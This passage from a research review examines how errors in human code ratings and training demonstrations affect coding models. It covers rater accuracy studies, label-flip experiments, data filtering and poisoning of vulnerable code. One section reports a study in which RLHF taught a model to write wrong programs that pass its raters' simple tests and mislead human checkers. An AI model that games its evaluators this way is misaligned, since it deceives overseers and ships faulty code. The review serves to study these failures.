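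The survey was published by a union that campaigns for data workers, and it covers data workers in general, including people who rate search results. Its figures on time and training are opinions, with no measured error rate for comparison. Coding contractors can earn several times as much, so the findings on pay may not apply to them. The complaints about deadlines and training are more likely to apply, since they concern how companies organise the work. Xue and colleagues also blame deadlines and inexperience for the smells in open-source code, and add that experienced developers often ignore smells because the code still runs. Xue and colleagues did not test this explanation.

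BIRD's annotators had a second opinion and an expert reviewer, but they still misread columns that someone familiar with the database would have understood. This suggests that more time would help only if it let annotators learn about the data.

The table sets out the main audits, beginning with those most like contractors' demonstrations.

| Code and audit | Who wrote it | How the auditors checked it | What they found | What the check can miss |
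|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, Liu and colleagues | OpenAI, by hand | Compared outputs with new solutions | Defects in 18 of 164 (11%) | Inputs that nobody tried, errors in both versions |
| MBPP, Farrag | Crowdworkers with basic Python | Strongest available tests, then extra inputs | 8 of 91 failed the tests, 3 more failed on extra inputs | Most faults outside the original three tests |
| BIRD random sample, Jin and colleagues | Annotators with expert review | AI agent's reports, checked by people | 41 of 100 queries corrected | Errors the agent didn't report |
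| Spider, *N-Best Hypotheses Reranking for Text-To-SQL Systems* | Yale students | Researchers' own check | At least 0.7% wrong | Probably most errors, given the later count |
| Spider, *GBV-SQL* | Yale students | Audit of queries, questions and data | 245 errors in 1,034 examples | Doesn't isolate faults in the code |
| CodeSearchNet, Xue and colleagues | Open-source developers | SonarQube | Over 200,000 smells in about 450,000 functions | Code that does the wrong thing |
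| Public Python code, Improta and colleagues | Open-source developers | Semgrep, after reformatting | About 5% of functions flagged | Most logic errors |

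## Studies of people who rate code, and of models trained on their ratings

Reference solutions show how often people write faulty code, but not how often raters miss faults in code that a model has written. Nobody keeps a record of the faults raters overlook, so researchers test them on code with known faults. In these tests, experienced programmers miss many of the bugs and most of the vulnerabilities. Training still works when raters' labels contain a good deal of random error, but it works less well when raters tend to favour code that looks good.

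### OpenAI's contractors and planted bugs

The closest evidence on real contractors comes from OpenAI's *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024), whose reviewers came from the pool of people who rated answers for ChatGPT. They reported a median of five years' Python experience. They could run the code, consult manuals and decline tasks, though they declined only 4%. The median review took about 50 minutes, though most answers were a few hundred tokens long.

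To obtain code with known faults, OpenAI paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers. The contractors then described each bug as if they had found it in a code review. They also checked that a critic model, a language model that points out faults in an answer, missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. OpenAI did not strictly enforce this rule, but the rule made the bugs noticeably subtler. Other contractors then reviewed the altered code, as did ChatGPT and CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model that OpenAI had trained with RLHF to write critiques.

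Both models caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the contractors did. Raters who compared the reviews without knowing their source preferred the models' reviews more than 80% of the time. McAleese and colleagues think the main reason is that contractors wrote short reviews with few comments. They also mention that contractors lacked some knowledge, for instance of particular Python libraries, and that some bugs were difficult. They add that some people could surely beat the models, but that these contractors were representative of those who produced ChatGPT's training data.

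Planted bugs tend to be more severe and harder to spot than the bugs contractors normally report, so the researchers ran a second test on answers in which a rater had already found a clear fault during ordinary work. Raters preferred CriticGPT's reviews to the contractors' in 63% of these comparisons. This test favors the contractors, because a contractor had already caught every bug in it. Neither test includes faults that models make naturally and contractors miss.

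In another experiment, the researchers ran CriticGPT on many answers from ChatGPT's training data that a first rater had called "flawless". When it reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer again with the critique in view, and substantially lowered the rating in 24% of these cases. When a second contractor re-rated "flawless" answers without a critique, the rating fell that much in only 6% of cases. The two groups differ because CriticGPT had picked out the suspicious answers, so the 24% figure doesn't apply to all "flawless" answers. Most of the tasks also didn't involve code. Still, the low figure of 6% shows that a second opinion alone can leave many faults undiscovered.

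### Real bugs and invented ones

One of the paper's examples shows why a critic's reports need checking. The task was to write a function that opens files only if they are inside the folder `/safedir`. ChatGPT's answer only checked that the path began with `/safedir`, so it would also open a file in `/safedir_private`. CriticGPT flagged this vulnerability, but it also flagged opening the file in read-only mode as a possible source of vulnerabilities. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that it overstated the other problems in this code.

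A critique that lists more faults is more likely to include the real one, but also more likely to include some that don't exist. OpenAI's researchers adjusted this balance by generating 28 candidate critiques, scoring them with a reward model, and adding a bonus for each passage that a critique commented on. A larger bonus favours longer critiques, which miss fewer real faults but include more invented ones.

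Contractors working alone invented far fewer problems than either model. When they started from CriticGPT's draft, they often deleted some of its comments, and the resulting reviews were about as thorough as the model's own but contained fewer invented bugs. Invented bugs matter for training because a rater who believes one will mark down sound code. McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance between missed and invented bugs would produce the best labels.

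Critic models did not significantly help contractors judge solutions to hard problems from programming competitions. The contractors had 20 minutes to choose between a solution that passed the tests and one that failed, without running either, and their accuracy fell as the problems got harder. The researchers suspect the critic was at a disadvantage, because it had only one attempt to find the fault, while ChatGPT had needed many attempts to find a correct solution. The critic was an early model of GPT-4's size, and current models are far better programmers.

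### Correctness, speed and security

Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*, measured raters' accuracy separately for different kinds of fault. Their benchmark, CodePrefBench, contains 1,364 pairs of programs. In 660 pairs, one program is correct and the other fails tests. In 352, one runs faster than the other. In 207, one has a vulnerability that a static analyser detected, and the other is a version that GPT-4o repaired. The remaining 145 pairs record which of the two programs developers would rather use.

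Three developers from a team of 18 judged each pair, and the majority answer counted. Two thirds of the team had computer science degrees and nearly all had more than two years' experience, so they resemble the engineers who rated code for HelpSteer3-Preference. Each developer spent an average of 7.8 minutes on a pair.

The developers earned half a point when they judged two programs equally good. On this scoring, their accuracy was 84.9% for correctness, 74.9% for efficiency and 59.7% for security. Liu and colleagues also report how much of each score comes from ties, so readers can calculate how often the developers were right, undecided or wrong.

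| What differed | Chose the better program | Called a tie | Chose the worse program | Accuracy with ties as half | Judgements with "very high" confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 75.5% | 18.8% | 5.7% | 84.9% | 31.8% |
| Efficiency | 69.6% | 10.6% | 19.8% | 74.9% | 11.3% |
| Security | 22.8% | 73.9% | 3.3% | 59.7% | 19.2% |

The developers called nearly three quarters of the security pairs equally secure. When they did choose, they preferred the program without the vulnerability about 87% of the time. Nobody reported low confidence on any criterion, and "very high" confidence was more common for security than for efficiency, even though accuracy was much better for efficiency. The developers' notes suggest that the security results were weak partly because judging security requires specialist knowledge, whereas they could check correctness by trying the program out.

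Ties matter because rating forms don't always allow them. The form for HelpSteer3-Preference, for example, made raters choose at least "slightly better" unless neither answer was valid. If CodePrefBench's developers had tossed a coin for each tie, the vulnerable program would have won 40% of the security comparisons, and a reward model would still have learned to prefer the secure one. If neat presentation had led them to pick the vulnerable program in 70% of the ties, it would have won 55% of the comparisons, and the reward model would have learned to prefer it. Raters who judge overall quality and aren't prompted to think about security would probably notice even fewer vulnerabilities.

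The correctness figure may overstate performance. People wrote the correct programs in those pairs and models wrote the wrong ones, so differences in style could have revealed which program was correct. The programs were also short, whereas contractors now often review changes to whole projects.

Models of the time had different strengths. The best of them scored 99.5% on security and 81.2% on efficiency, but only 68.9% on correctness. Human judgement was expensive, costing an estimated $6.10 per pair even at California's minimum wage.

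### Disagreement and taste

Comparing raters with one another is easier than planting bugs, but how much they agree depends heavily on the question. OpenAI's contractors agreed fairly well on whether a critique had found a specified bug, but they often disagreed about which of two critiques was better overall, especially when they had no description of a known bug. Liu and colleagues drew on 309 programming tasks for the overall-preference part of CodePrefBench, but only 145 pairs remained after they excluded ties and conflicting choices.

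*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) examined ratings that researchers use to test models as judges of software. When nine people rated the readability of code, their agreement was 0.23, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. An average can also hide strong disagreement on some items. Three people who rated code summaries gave identical scores to 30% to 64% of items, depending on the criterion, but their agreement was near or below zero on another 3% to 12%. The figure of 0.897 for HelpSteer3-Preference isn't directly comparable, because it uses a different formula and comes from filtered ratings.

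Those raters also typically chose "better" over "slightly better". Wang and colleagues suspect that the supplier may have trained them to do so, explicitly or implicitly. If so, the strength of a label is weak evidence of how clearly one answer was better.

Some disagreement is a matter of taste, with no error on either side. *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026) isolates taste by showing 73 annotators pairs of solutions to the same problem that differ in one respect, such as the amount of commenting, and telling them what the difference is. In *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026), the strongest model judges matched developers' preferences only 6% to 18% better than random guessing, and they differed significantly from developers on 6 of 11 standard aspects of code quality. A company that replaced its human raters with models would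 therefore change the preferences recorded in its labels, whether or not the number of mistakes changed.

### Letting raters run the code

It is hard to tell what a program does by reading it, so some platforms run it for the rater. *BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a website where users make a request, see the results of two anonymous models' programs, and vote for one. They can click through the web page or game and edit the code. The site collected more than 14,000 conversations in five months. The researchers kept 4,731 votes after dropping conversations with only one exchange or no running code.

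People were not asked to judge the same programs with and without running them, so we can't tell from the votes how much running code improves human judgement. Of 15 models tested both ways on predicting the users' votes, 13 did better when they also received the programs' output, such as screenshots. GPT-4o improved from 54.6% to 63.8%, and the best model reached 66.2%. Random guessing would score about a third, because a tie was also an option. Two related models got worse, one of them falling from 57.3% to 46.8%.

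These results suggest that users vote largely on what they see on the screen, but they don't show that the votes are correct. Typical requests included web pages, games and diagrams. Running these programs immediately reveals a broken button, but running `find_user` wouldn't reveal its pasted username. OpenAI's contractors could also run code, and they still caught fewer bugs than the models did.

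### Flipping labels on purpose

McAleese and colleagues assumed, but did not test, that raters who catch more bugs produce labels that train a better model. A test would have required collecting separate sets of labels with and without the critics' help and training a model on each, which they considered too expensive. They also cautioned that critics may introduce consistent biases into the labels, which could make the trained model worse.

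A cheaper experiment starts with good labels and damages some of them. Gao, Alon and Metzler (*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, 2024) treated the preferences of a large reward model as correct and reversed a chosen share of them. They then trained a smaller model on the result using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from preference labels without a separate reward model, and measured how often the trained model's answers beat those of its starting version.

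When fewer than 30% of the labels were wrong, each further ten percentage points of error lowered this win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped when 45% of the labels were wrong but did harm at 50%. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) found a similar tolerance in reward models, whose accuracy barely changed until 30% to 40% of the labels were wrong. The models' confidence did change, as expected from the earlier calculation for random errors.

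By this standard, CodePrefBench's developers would produce usable labels for correctness and efficiency. If they had broken ties by coin toss, about 15% of their correctness labels and 25% of their efficiency labels would have been wrong. For security, 40% would have been wrong, which is around the point where each extra error starts to do much more harm.

The comparison is loose. Gao and colleagues trained a model with 770 million parameters, very small by current standards, to write summaries and dialogue. They tested completely random errors, errors that were more likely when two answers were close in quality, and random errors in the underlying scores. All three did similar damage, but none consistently favoured one kind of answer, whereas a rater swayed by neat comments would.

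The effect of labelling errors depends on which labels are wrong. In *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025), the chance of an error varied from one example to the next, and the performance of standard DPO fell rapidly as errors became more common. A modified method that estimated how likely each label was to be wrong lost less performance. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) corrects for random errors but, like the correction described earlier, needs a known error rate. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) describes attacks in which someone reverses a small, carefully selected set of preferences to steer a model towards a chosen behaviour. Contractors who overlook bugs do so unintentionally, but their mistakes are also concentrated in particular kinds of comparison.

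### Labels that favour presentation

The reward models that Wang and colleagues trained on HelpSteer3-Preference were sensitive to presentation. The researchers tested them on RM-Bench, which pairs right and wrong answers on several subjects, including code, and varies the answers' length and formatting. A reward model trained only on the code labels chose the right answer 94.0% of the time when that answer was also longer or better formatted. When the wrong answer had that advantage, the figure dropped to 52.2%, close to chance. Models trained only on the general or the science labels scored 67.5% and 70.1% on these harder pairs.

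On coding questions alone, the code-trained model scored 65.5% on RM-Bench and 54.8% on JudgeBench, a similar benchmark. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because the benchmarks measure only correctness, not the comments and style that the raters also considered.

Adding the general and science labels raised the two coding scores to 69.3% and 66.7%. Wang and colleagues then used this broader reward model to train Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, whose coding score on the WildBench benchmark rose from 51.7 to 62.0. A language model grades the answers in WildBench, so some of that gain may come from better presentation.

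Comments in code can mislead a preference model even if no person has rated its training data. Liu and colleagues trained the small CodeFavor models on two kinds of machine-made comparison. For the first, a larger model took commits from public projects, discarded trivial changes and rewrote the code before and after each change as a pair. For the second, a weak model wrote a program and a stronger one criticised and revised it. Training raised Mistral Nemo's average accuracy on CodePrefBench's correctness, efficiency and security pairs from 68.0% to 77.7%. The much larger model that supplied the revisions scored 76.1%.

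CodeFavor's developers removed comments from the revised programs before training, and they normally removed them from the test programs too. When they left comments in the test programs, accuracy at judging correctness fell from 63.0% to 59.1% for one model and from 59.5% to 53.3% for another. They suspect that models add comments that make faulty code look correct, and that these comments mislead other models judging the code.

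### A model that learned to pass its raters' tests

A coding model trained on fallible raters' judgments may also learn to write bugs that the raters are likely to miss. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using programming problems with an average of 34 tests each. They had too few human ratings to train a reward model for code, so they based the reward on how their raters checked programs. In a pilot study, the raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The researchers therefore rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, almost as high as the correlation of 0.63 between the raters themselves.

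Ten students with experience in Python then judged programs the model wrote before and after this training. They had ten minutes per program, could run their own tests, and earned more for correct verdicts. Their approval rate was 14.3 percentage points higher for the programs written after training, but those programs were no more likely to be correct. The students' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. On problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, they accepted 47.9% of the later programs, compared with 29.6% of the earlier ones. They spent slightly longer on the later programs, so they hadn't become careless.

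The trained model's faulty programs often passed all of the three to five tests a student wrote, which the model had never seen. One program passed four of a student's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The faulty programs also had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, which made them hard to read, so the students had to rely on testing. They contained fewer obvious errors, such as reading past the end of a list, which the students tended to look for first. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded a model for passing every test, its programs became more correct and misled the students far less.

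This experiment used no human labels in training. Its results therefore apply more to contractors who write a few simple tests than to those who compare answers, although the tests did mimic the way people check code.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious flaws in the experiment's software, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* (ICLR Blogposts). Their strongest objections concern a companion experiment, in which a model answered questions about long stories. The software cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of them no longer contained enough information to answer the question, and it never gave the reward model the story. After they fixed these problems and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward while losing accuracy. In the programming experiment, the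 software truncated about 30% to 35% of the prompts and limited answers to 384 tokens. That limit may have encouraged the dense code that the students found hard to read.

The critics did not retrain the programming model or repeat the study with human raters. They write in a version posted on the forum LessWrong, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, that they would be somewhat surprised if the cuts explained most of the programming result. The original researchers replied there that such cuts are common in popular training software and that many companies may have the same problem. Results from the model rewarded for passing every test are further evidence that the weak reward mattered. If that model had the same limits, as seems likely, the cuts alone can't explain why the other model's programs misled the students so much more often.

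## Experiments that vary the share of flawed code in training data

Researchers can test how many errors preference training tolerates by flipping labels on purpose. The equivalent test for demonstrations is to train copies of the same model on code with different shares of flawed examples and compare what they write. Researchers have done this with open-source functions, deliberately faulty answers and other models' failed attempts, but not with contractors' work. Models wrote less insecure or untidy code when such code was removed from their training data. Models trained on wrong solutions to hard problems, however, often did nearly as well as models trained on correct ones. These results differ mainly because the experiments measured different things.

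### Removing flagged code from open-source data

In the largest of these experiments, Improta and colleagues used 4.4 million Python functions from The Stack, a public collection of open-source code, and paired each with a description taken from its documentation. Semgrep had flagged roughly 5% of the functions, and another 0.84% weren't valid Python. They fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder, a 1.3-billion-parameter model, once on the full set and once without the flagged and invalid functions. Each version then wrote functions from the same 551,641 descriptions.

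Semgrep flagged 5.85% of the functions written by the model trained on the full set and 2.16% of those written by the model trained on the cleaned set. One description asked for a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, of a vehicle's listing number. Both models wrote functions that did this, but the model trained on the full set used MD5, an old algorithm with known weaknesses, while the other used the stronger SHA-256.

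The output rate of 5.85% is close to the 4.98% in the training data, as the theory of imitation predicts, but the match is partly a coincidence because the faults were of different kinds. Lapses in good practice, such as opening a file without specifying its text encoding, affected about half of the flagged training functions but made up only a quarter of the output issues. Most output issues concerned maintainability. For example, the model often left the parentheses off a method call or wrote an `if` statement whose branches did the same thing. These faults were much rarer in the training data, so the model seems to have produced many of them itself.

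The cleaned set contained nothing that Semgrep flags, so the 2.16% that remained after cleaning must also have another source. Pretraining is the most likely source, since Semgrep flagged 7.09% of the model's functions before any fine-tuning.

Cleaning reduced some kinds of fault much more than others. The counts below follow from the totals and percentages that Improta and colleagues report.

| Type of issue in the output | Trained on the full set | Trained on the cleaned set | Reduction |
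|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainability | 47,900 | 13,800 | 71% |
| Good practice | 18,400 | 4,600 | 75% |
| Security | 5,000 | 2,800 | 45% |
| Correctness | 1,900 | 1,300 | 32% |

The main result is therefore mostly about untidy code. Security issues fell by just under half, still a large effect for a filter that removed about 6% of the data.

Cleaning the training set hardly changed the model's ability to write working code. The model solved 51% of the HumanEval problems after training on the full set and 50% after training on the cleaned set, compared with 39% before fine-tuning. This doesn't show that bugs in training data are harmless, because the filter left nearly all the ordinary bugs in place. Only about 6% of the flagged functions had a correctness issue, or roughly 0.3% of the training set. HumanEval is also too small to reliably detect a change of two or three percentage points.

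A more serious limitation is that the study used Semgrep both to select the functions to remove and to score the results. A model trained without the patterns Semgrep detects will naturally produce fewer of them, but it may still produce vulnerabilities that Semgrep can't detect. Improta and colleagues checked 400 of Semgrep's reports by hand and found that 97.75% were genuine. This rules out false alarms as the explanation, but doesn't measure how many faults Semgrep missed. A second analyser, or security experts reading a sample of the output, would have been a stronger test.

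The experiment also covers only one small model and one language. Its training pairs resemble short demonstrations, and in a hand check of 200 pairs, the descriptions scored 2.84 out of 3 for how well they summarised the code. However, the code comes from open-source developers, who don't work to a brief as contractors do.

### Rewriting code smells

Xue and colleagues repaired flawed functions instead of deleting them. SonarQube had found code smells in some of the functions in CodeSearchNet, and they had a large DeepSeek model rewrite those functions, which removed 91.6% of the smells. They then fine-tuned three smaller models on the original and the rewritten collections and had each write 1,000 functions.

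The paper's summary reports that fine-tuning on the rewritten data reduced smells by 79.6% for one model and 83.1% for another, compared with fine-tuning on the original data. Compared with the models before any fine-tuning, the reductions were 75.2% and 79.4%. The summary's figures leave out the third model, for which the reductions on the two comparisons were 61.0% and 59.2%, respectively.

| Model | Smells before fine-tuning | After training on original code | After training on rewritten code |
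|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V1 | 152 | 159 | 62 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 137 | 167 | 34 |
| Qwen-Coder | 126 | 154 | 26 |

Most of the smells were names that broke Python's conventions. For DeepSeek-V2, such names accounted for 108 of the 133 smells that disappeared. As in the experiment by Improta and colleagues, the same analyser selected the code to change and scored the output.

The rewritten data also seemed to make the models more accurate. Xue and colleagues hid one line in each of 1,000 functions, asked the models to fill it in, and ran the projects' tests. Qwen-Coder got 81.6% right before fine-tuning, 78.7% after training on the original open-source code, and 88.3% after training on the rewritten code. The other two models also got slightly worse after training on the original code and better after training on the rewritten code.

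It's not obvious why better names and shorter parameter lists would help a model to fill in a missing line correctly. The rewriting also introduced some errors, as only 91.3% of the rewrites in 50 projects with working tests preserved the code's behaviour. A language model's rewrite may be easier for another model to learn from, whether or not it removes a smell. Xue and colleagues could have tested this by also having the DeepSeek model rewrite functions that had no smells.

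A much smaller experiment dealt only with security. Xia and Alalfi (2025), in *Taught by the Flawed*, used a quarter of the same Python collection and removed the 6% of functions that the security analyser Bandit had flagged. They fine-tuned CodeT5, an older model, on the data with and without those functions and tested both versions on five requests. Most of the output was unusable. When asked for code to run a shell command, for example, both versions wrote code that repeated the same checks dozens of times and never ran anything.

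The two versions differed in security on only one request, which was almost the same task as `find_user`. The version trained on all the data pasted the username into the SQL query. The version trained on the filtered data used placeholders, but it repeated a condition many times and the query would not have run. Xia and Alalfi call their evidence weak, and a single broken query adds very little to the larger studies.

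### Increasing the share of bad examples

Filtering compares only two levels of flawed code, so researchers have to add flawed examples step by step to see how the effect grows. Cotroneo, Improta and colleagues (2023) did this in *Vulnerabilities in AI Code Generators* with a set of 823 short Python examples. They were studying deliberate tampering by an attacker, but the same vulnerable code would affect a model the same way if someone had written it carelessly.

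With no vulnerable examples in training, none of the three models wrote vulnerable code on the test prompts. When 2.9% of the training examples were vulnerable, the two pretrained models wrote vulnerable code on 12% to 41% of the relevant prompts, depending on the model and the type of vulnerability. The rate kept rising as the researchers added more, reaching 81% in the worst case when vulnerable examples made up 5.8% of the training set. The pretrained models' code stayed about as similar to the reference solutions as before, so a check on general quality would not have revealed the problem.

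The rise from 5.8% to 81% does not directly measure amplification, because the two percentages have different bases. The 5.8% is a share of all training examples, most of which had nothing to do with the vulnerability, while the 81% comes from test prompts that the researchers chose to invite it. For two of the three types of vulnerability, the collection contained only 73 examples, and the test had 33 prompts of each type. If those prompts came from the same 73 examples, as seems likely, only 40 were left for training, and at the highest level all 40 were vulnerable. The model would then have seen no secure examples of that type during fine-tuning.

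Contractors' errors could be similarly concentrated, for instance if a few people with insecure habits write most of a company's database code. But this experiment's effect sizes probably don't carry over, because the models were small and old and each percentage is based on 33 or 34 prompts.

*How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (Ouyang, T and Jin, 2025) reports a similar test on GPT-4o, a much more capable model. Each fine-tuning run used 6,000 examples, and the share that were correct varied from 10% to 90%. In the coding part, the wrong examples were all obviously wrong. A language model graded each fine-tuned model's answers to 100 coding questions.

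| Correct share of training examples | Answers graded poor or dangerous | Answers graded excellent |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 49% | 8% |
| 25% | 29% | 11% |
| 50% | 10% | 18% |
| 75% | 5% | 17% |
| 90% | 3% | 20% |
| No fine-tuning | 4% | 24% |

Even when half of the training examples were wrong, the model gave poor or dangerous answers only 10% of the time. GPT-4o could already program well, and a single pass through 6,000 examples didn't erase that ability. The researchers also generated the answers at temperature 0, which suppresses errors that differ from one example to the next. When 90% of the examples were wrong, the damage was severe. One function written by the model trained on that mix saved support tickets by pasting the customer's text directly into an SQL command.

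Ouyang and colleagues contradict themselves about smaller amounts of bad data. In their abstract, they say that 10% to 25% incorrect examples dramatically worsen performance in the subject but not moral alignment, meaning whether the model gives harmful answers to unrelated questions. In their results section, they call the effect on both insignificant. In their conclusion, they describe a dramatic drop in both when only 10% of the data is wrong. For coding, the figures support the results section. With only 100 questions, the rates of 3% and 5% are practically the same as the untouched model's 4%. There were slightly fewer excellent answers, but the experiment can't show whether the wrong examples caused this, because the researchers didn't fine-tune a model on entirely correct data.

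Two of the three researchers work for Invisible Technologies, a data vendor with a commercial interest in warnings about bad data. This is another reason to rely on the paper's tables rather than its conclusion.

None of the coding models became less morally aligned, even when 90% of their training examples were wrong. Other experiments have found broad misalignment after training on insecure code. A later section discusses why the results differ.

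The set of 6,000 examples is closer in size to a batch of contractors' demonstrations than The Stack is, but its errors are less realistic. A reviewer would probably reject an obviously wrong answer and miss a subtly wrong one. Ouyang and colleagues tested both kinds in finance, health and law, and found that models trained mostly on subtle errors generally performed better than those trained mostly on obvious ones. The same may be true of code, although the grading model could also have missed subtle errors.

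### When wrong solutions do little harm

In *OpenCodeReasoning*, Ahmad, Narenthiran and colleagues (2025) at Nvidia found that removing wrong programs from their training data made the trained model perform worse, although they had expected it to help. They collected 445,618 solutions that the model DeepSeek-R1 had written for programming-competition problems, each containing its reasoning and final program. They fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on three versions of this data and tested it on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent competition problems.

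The model scored 54.1% after training on all the data, 47.0% after training on the 151,251 solutions that passed their tests, and 52.3% after training on an equal number that failed every test. On another benchmark, CodeContests, it scored 15.3% with the correct solutions and 15.5% with the incorrect ones. Ahmad and colleagues kept the failed solutions, prioritizing variety of problems over correctness.

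This doesn't show that models learn more from wrong programs than from right ones. DeepSeek-R1 tended to fail on harder problems, so the incorrect set contained harder problems than the correct set. The unfiltered set was also about three times as large as either of the others. A fairer comparison would use a right and a wrong solution to each problem.

In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested what a model learns from worked solutions. They used mathematics for both training and evaluation in these tests, so the results apply to code only indirectly. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters averaged 56.7% on four benchmarks before fine-tuning and 66.3% after training on about 4,600 solutions with correct answers. Training on the same number of solutions with wrong answers still raised its average to 63.1%. Most of the 3.2-point gap comes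 from a single competition with 30 problems, where the model solved 12 after training on correct solutions and 9 after training on wrong ones.

Training also still worked when the reasoning contained many errors. When Li and colleagues replaced 70% of the digits in the correct solutions with random ones, the model still averaged 62.0%, though the average fell to 2.7% when they randomised every digit. Shuffling all the reasoning steps did more harm than randomising 70% of the digits. It lowered the average to 56.1%, so the training no longer helped. The researchers conclude that the model was mainly learning how to structure a long argument, including how to check its work and go back after a mistake.

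Work on coding agents, which edit whole software projects, seems to support the same conclusion. In *SERA*, Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026) had a model change a project and describe the change, then try to reproduce it from the description alone. They called the second attempt verified if it contained all the lines of the first. Models trained on up to 7,400 verified, partly verified or unverified attempts fixed real faults in open-source projects about equally well. Shen and colleagues suggest that even an incorrect attempt can teach a model how to turn a request into a code change.

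But "unverified" code here could still be correct, because the researchers only compared the text of the two attempts and didn't run tests on either. A second attempt could solve the problem in different words, or reproduce a bug from the first. The experiment shows that this particular check wasn't worth making, but it doesn't show that wrong code is harmless.

### Why the results differ

Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, provide the best evidence for reconciling these findings, because they compared several kinds of wrong example. In one experiment, they trained three small models on sets of 354 solutions to MBPP, the collection of short Python problems written by crowdworkers. The crowdworkers wrote some of the solutions, and others came from a larger model and had either passed all the tests or failed at least one.

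Models trained on the wrong model-written solutions scored 3 to 17 percentage points higher than those trained on the crowdworkers' solutions. Training on the correct model-written solutions added another 2 to 6 points. The same model had written both the correct and the wrong solutions, mostly for the same problems, so this comparison isolates the effect of correctness better than the one in *OpenCodeReasoning*. The exact gaps are uncertain because the benchmark had only 200 problems and the researchers reported each model's best score during training, but the three kinds of training data ranked in the same order for all three models.

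Chandra and colleagues think that the crowdworkers' solutions did worst because their style was furthest from what the models would write. When a language model paraphrased those solutions, scores rose by 5 to 18 points. This could also explain why the rewritten code in the smell-cleaning study improved accuracy. If they are right, correctness still matters, but a change of style can have a larger effect that hides the effect of correctness.

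How flawed the examples are also matters. Chandra and colleagues read a small sample of one model's reasoning about mathematics problems and found only minor problems in 6 of 10 wrong answers, and fundamental flaws in 4 of 10 correct ones. A set of "wrong" examples can therefore contain a lot of sound reasoning. To avoid this, the researchers had a model write solutions that were flawed throughout, with invented formulas and false lemmas, and mixed them with ordinary correct ones. As the flawed share rose from zero to 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, accuracy fell from 23% to 18%, 14%, 12% and 8%. The model had scored 12% before this training, so training entirely on flawed solutions made it worse.

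The table puts these results together. The figures from Chandra and colleagues are for their smallest Gemma model, with 2 billion parameters.

| Test | Wrong examples used in training | Score after correct examples | Score after wrong examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench, Ahmad and colleagues | Programs that failed every test, on harder problems | 47.0% | 52.3% |
| School mathematics, Chandra and colleagues | Reasoning with a wrong final answer | 38% | 40% |
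| Four mathematics benchmarks, Li and colleagues | Reasoning with a wrong final answer | 66.3% | 63.1% |
| MBPP, Chandra and colleagues | Programs that failed at least one test | 29% | 26% |
| Countdown, Chandra and colleagues | Reasoning with a wrong final answer | 36% | 16% |
| Competition mathematics, Chandra and colleagues | Reasoning flawed throughout | 23% | 8% |

Countdown is a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach an exact target. Partly correct reasoning is less useful there because one wrong operation spoils the result. In programming, flawed examples can both help and hurt a model. A contractor who misreads one requirement may still show a sensible way to break up the problem, but a model that copies the misreading will fail the task.

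The researchers who trained models on wrong solutions also measured different outcomes. They counted correct answers or passed tests and did not look for vulnerabilities. A model can get better at solving problems while also learning to write insecure code, and the filtering experiments show that the two need not be closely linked. Improta and colleagues cut security issues by nearly half without a measurable change in HumanEval scores, and Cotroneo and colleagues made their models much less secure with hardly any change in how closely the code matched the reference solutions. The findings on wrong solutions therefore give no reason to think that insecure demonstrations are harmless.

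The errors probably also differ in how often they repeat. Attempts at competition problems can fail in many ways, so most of their errors should cancel out, while insecure habits recur in nearly the same form. Burns and colleagues compared scattered and patterned mistakes in labels, but none of the coding experiments here did the same for demonstrations. That would require two sets of demonstrations with the same number of faulty programs, one with a different fault in each program and one with the same fault in all of them.

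## What released models reveal about bugs seen in training

In the fine-tuning experiments, researchers chose the flawed code and mostly trained small models on it. Released models learned from whatever mixture of good and bad code their developers collected, which the developers rarely publish. Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026) found in *Model See, Model Do?* that only two of the 50 best models on a coding leaderboard had public training data. In the few models they could check, a bug was more likely to appear in the output if it had appeared in the training data. But the models also wrote many human bugs that the researchers could not find in that data. Newer models still write a lot of insecure code unless someone asks for secure code, and nobody outside the companies can trace that code to its source.

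### Looking bugs up in the training data

Al-Kaswan and colleagues used a set of 16,899 bugs from open-source Java projects that programmers later fixed, each by changing a single statement. They searched The Stack v2, a 68-terabyte collection of public code, for the buggy and fixed versions of each line. StarCoder2, an open coding model, was trained on this collection, which also supplied much of the training code for two other small open models, Mellum-4B and SmolLM3.

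The search used an index that divides every file into blocks of 50 characters, ignoring spaces, and stores a fingerprint of each block. Any stretch of 99 characters must contain at least one whole block, so the researchers padded shorter lines with the code on either side. The index gives a false match only about 0.1% of the time, but the matching block may cover only half of a short line and miss the character that distinguishes the bug from the fix. Some pairs may therefore count as "both found" when the collection contains only one version.

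| Found in the training data | Pairs | Share | Average number of commits before the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither version | 11,286 | 67% | 4,735 |
| Only the fix | 2,335 | 14% | 6,373 |
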